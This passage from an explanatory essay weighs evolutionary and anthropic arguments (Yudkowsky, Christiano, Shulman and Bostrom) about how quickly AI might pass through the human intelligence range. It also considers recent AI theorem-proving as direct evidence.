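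Yudkowsky doubts that people are already 99% over any such threshold, and machines may be able to go further in how they pass on skills. A child spends some twenty years learning what its parents' generation knew, and still learns only a fraction of it. A trained AI system can be copied in full, so thousands of copies can have the same skills at once. This could be a large further gain, but it comes from the way computers store information, and the history of apes provides no evidence of its size.

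The culture objection weakens the argument more than Christiano's does. The chimpanzee comparison is still evidence that a small change can have a large effect, but only when the change takes a species over a threshold. Expecting the same of machines near the human level requires believing that there is another threshold there, and human evolution can't show that there is.

### Why our own history is a biased sample

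Intelligence could be very hard to produce even though blind evolution produced it, as Shulman and Bostrom show by comparing two possibilities. Human-level intelligence might develop on most planets with life, or it might take extraordinary luck and develop on only 1 such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, as with the Great Filter, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it happened, so the fact that humans evolved may not help us decide between the two.

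Whether it helps depends on an unsettled dispute in philosophy, which Shulman and Bostrom explain with a coin toss. God creates ten people if the coin lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, and puts them in numbered rooms. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely. Some philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which holds that your existence is evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely before you learn your room number, so heads and tails are equally likely once you learn it.

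Self-indication overwhelmingly favours the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be far more observers like us. It does so almost regardless of what biologists find, which Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge may seem objectionable. If we use self-sampling alone, we need evidence that our existence does not guarantee to judge how easily intelligence evolves.

Other animals provide some evidence of how readily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories and the ability to use tools. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. People could have existed without clever octopuses or crows, so these cases suggest that a good deal of intelligence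 evolves fairly readily once nervous systems exist. They don't show how readily it evolves from there to the human level, which no other living species has reached.

The timing of evolution helps with that stretch. As the lockpicker example implies, hard steps, which would typically take longer than a planet stays habitable, should be scattered through its history. Suppose there were seven, and the last has just happened after 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of the other six fell within the 6 million years since the human/chimpanzee ancestor is about

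6 × 6 million / 4.5 billion

or 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one hard step occurred in that time. The one they allow could be the step to human intelligence itself. Yudkowsky's argument that the interval was too short even for that is right if the step could begin only after the split from chimpanzees.

So luck probably doesn't explain the path from ape to human, which gives some support to the idea that small changes were enough. Luck could still explain much earlier steps, such as the origin of life, but that makes little difference to what machines could achieve, because engineers don't have to repeat those steps and can study existing brains.

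It matters more for the idea of building AI by imitating evolution. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal brains within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10¹⁶. If intelligence evolved on Earth only through great luck, the simulation would also have to cover many planets.

### How quickly machines would pass through the human range

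Bostrom argued that the minds of a dull person and a clever one are nearly indistinguishable on a broader view, and that the gap between them looks large only to people. If so, a machine that improved steadily would pass quickly from the first person's level to the second's.

The faster ability rose in the past, the narrower the human range is relative to the total rise. The human range, from 3 SD below average to 3 SD above it, is 6 SD wide. If ability rose by 0.0001 SD per generation after the split from chimpanzees, the total rise is 28 SD, and the human range is about a fifth of that. At 0.0005 SD per generation, the total rise is 140 SD, and the human range is about 4% of that. Nobody knows the true rate, and ability may not lie on a single scale from ape to genius.

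Even a narrow range takes a long time to cross at a low speed. Bostrom's book gives the speed as

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles every year while the difficulty stays the same, the rate of improvement doubles every year too, but if the difficulty also doubles, the rate doesn't change. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book *Superintelligence*, calls the case for a fast takeoff weak. It argues that the case depends on effort growing enormously, as people invest more and the machine then begins to improve itself.

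The minimum-intelligence argument doesn't help estimate the numerator or the denominator of that fraction. It is about the level of human intelligence, and a machine could reach that level and then improve quickly or slowly.

To judge the difficulty of building intelligent machines, Yudkowsky points out that evolution took far longer to produce *Homo erectus* than to get from *Homo erectus* to modern people. He would therefore be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build a machine equal to *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach the human level. Davis doubts that such comparisons can be extended to higher levels of intelligence. Exceptional minds are rare, so researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the abilities that everyone shares. Both points are reasonable, but neither lets anyone estimate how many years it would take to get from one level to the next.

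### Direct evidence from AI systems

AI systems can now be tested directly, which is better evidence than an analogy with apes. In 2026 they proved theorems that the best human mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove. This bears most on whether intelligence above the human level is possible, and it holds whether or not human intelligence is at an evolutionary equilibrium. The proofs don't establish that the machines are more intelligent than people in every way, since a machine can also succeed by trying more approaches than anyone has time for.

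The proofs are also evidence about how quickly machines pass through the human range. In September 2021, Yudkowsky judged that two leading systems, the language model GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero, were neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee. The proofs came only five years later. Chess programs took much longer to pass through the human range. One first entered human tournaments in 1967, playing at an amateur level, and none won a match against the reigning world champion until 1997.

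Mathematics may suit machines unusually well, because a computer can check a formal proof, so a system can find out whether it has succeeded without waiting for a person. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that mathematicians are held back only by the speed of their thinking, whereas particle physicists have to wait for new accelerators. A machine could therefore overtake people in mathematics within a few years but take much longer in fields that depend on slow experiments.

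A proof is weak evidence about whether small design changes have large effects, because it doesn't show what changed between one system and the next. The Go program AlphaGo is more relevant, since Yudkowsky points out that it added little to earlier AI technology and yet broke the trend in how well computers played. It is an example of a modest change with a large effect, though only in one game. To find out how common such changes are near the human level, researchers would have to compare successive AI systems while holding computing power and training data constant.
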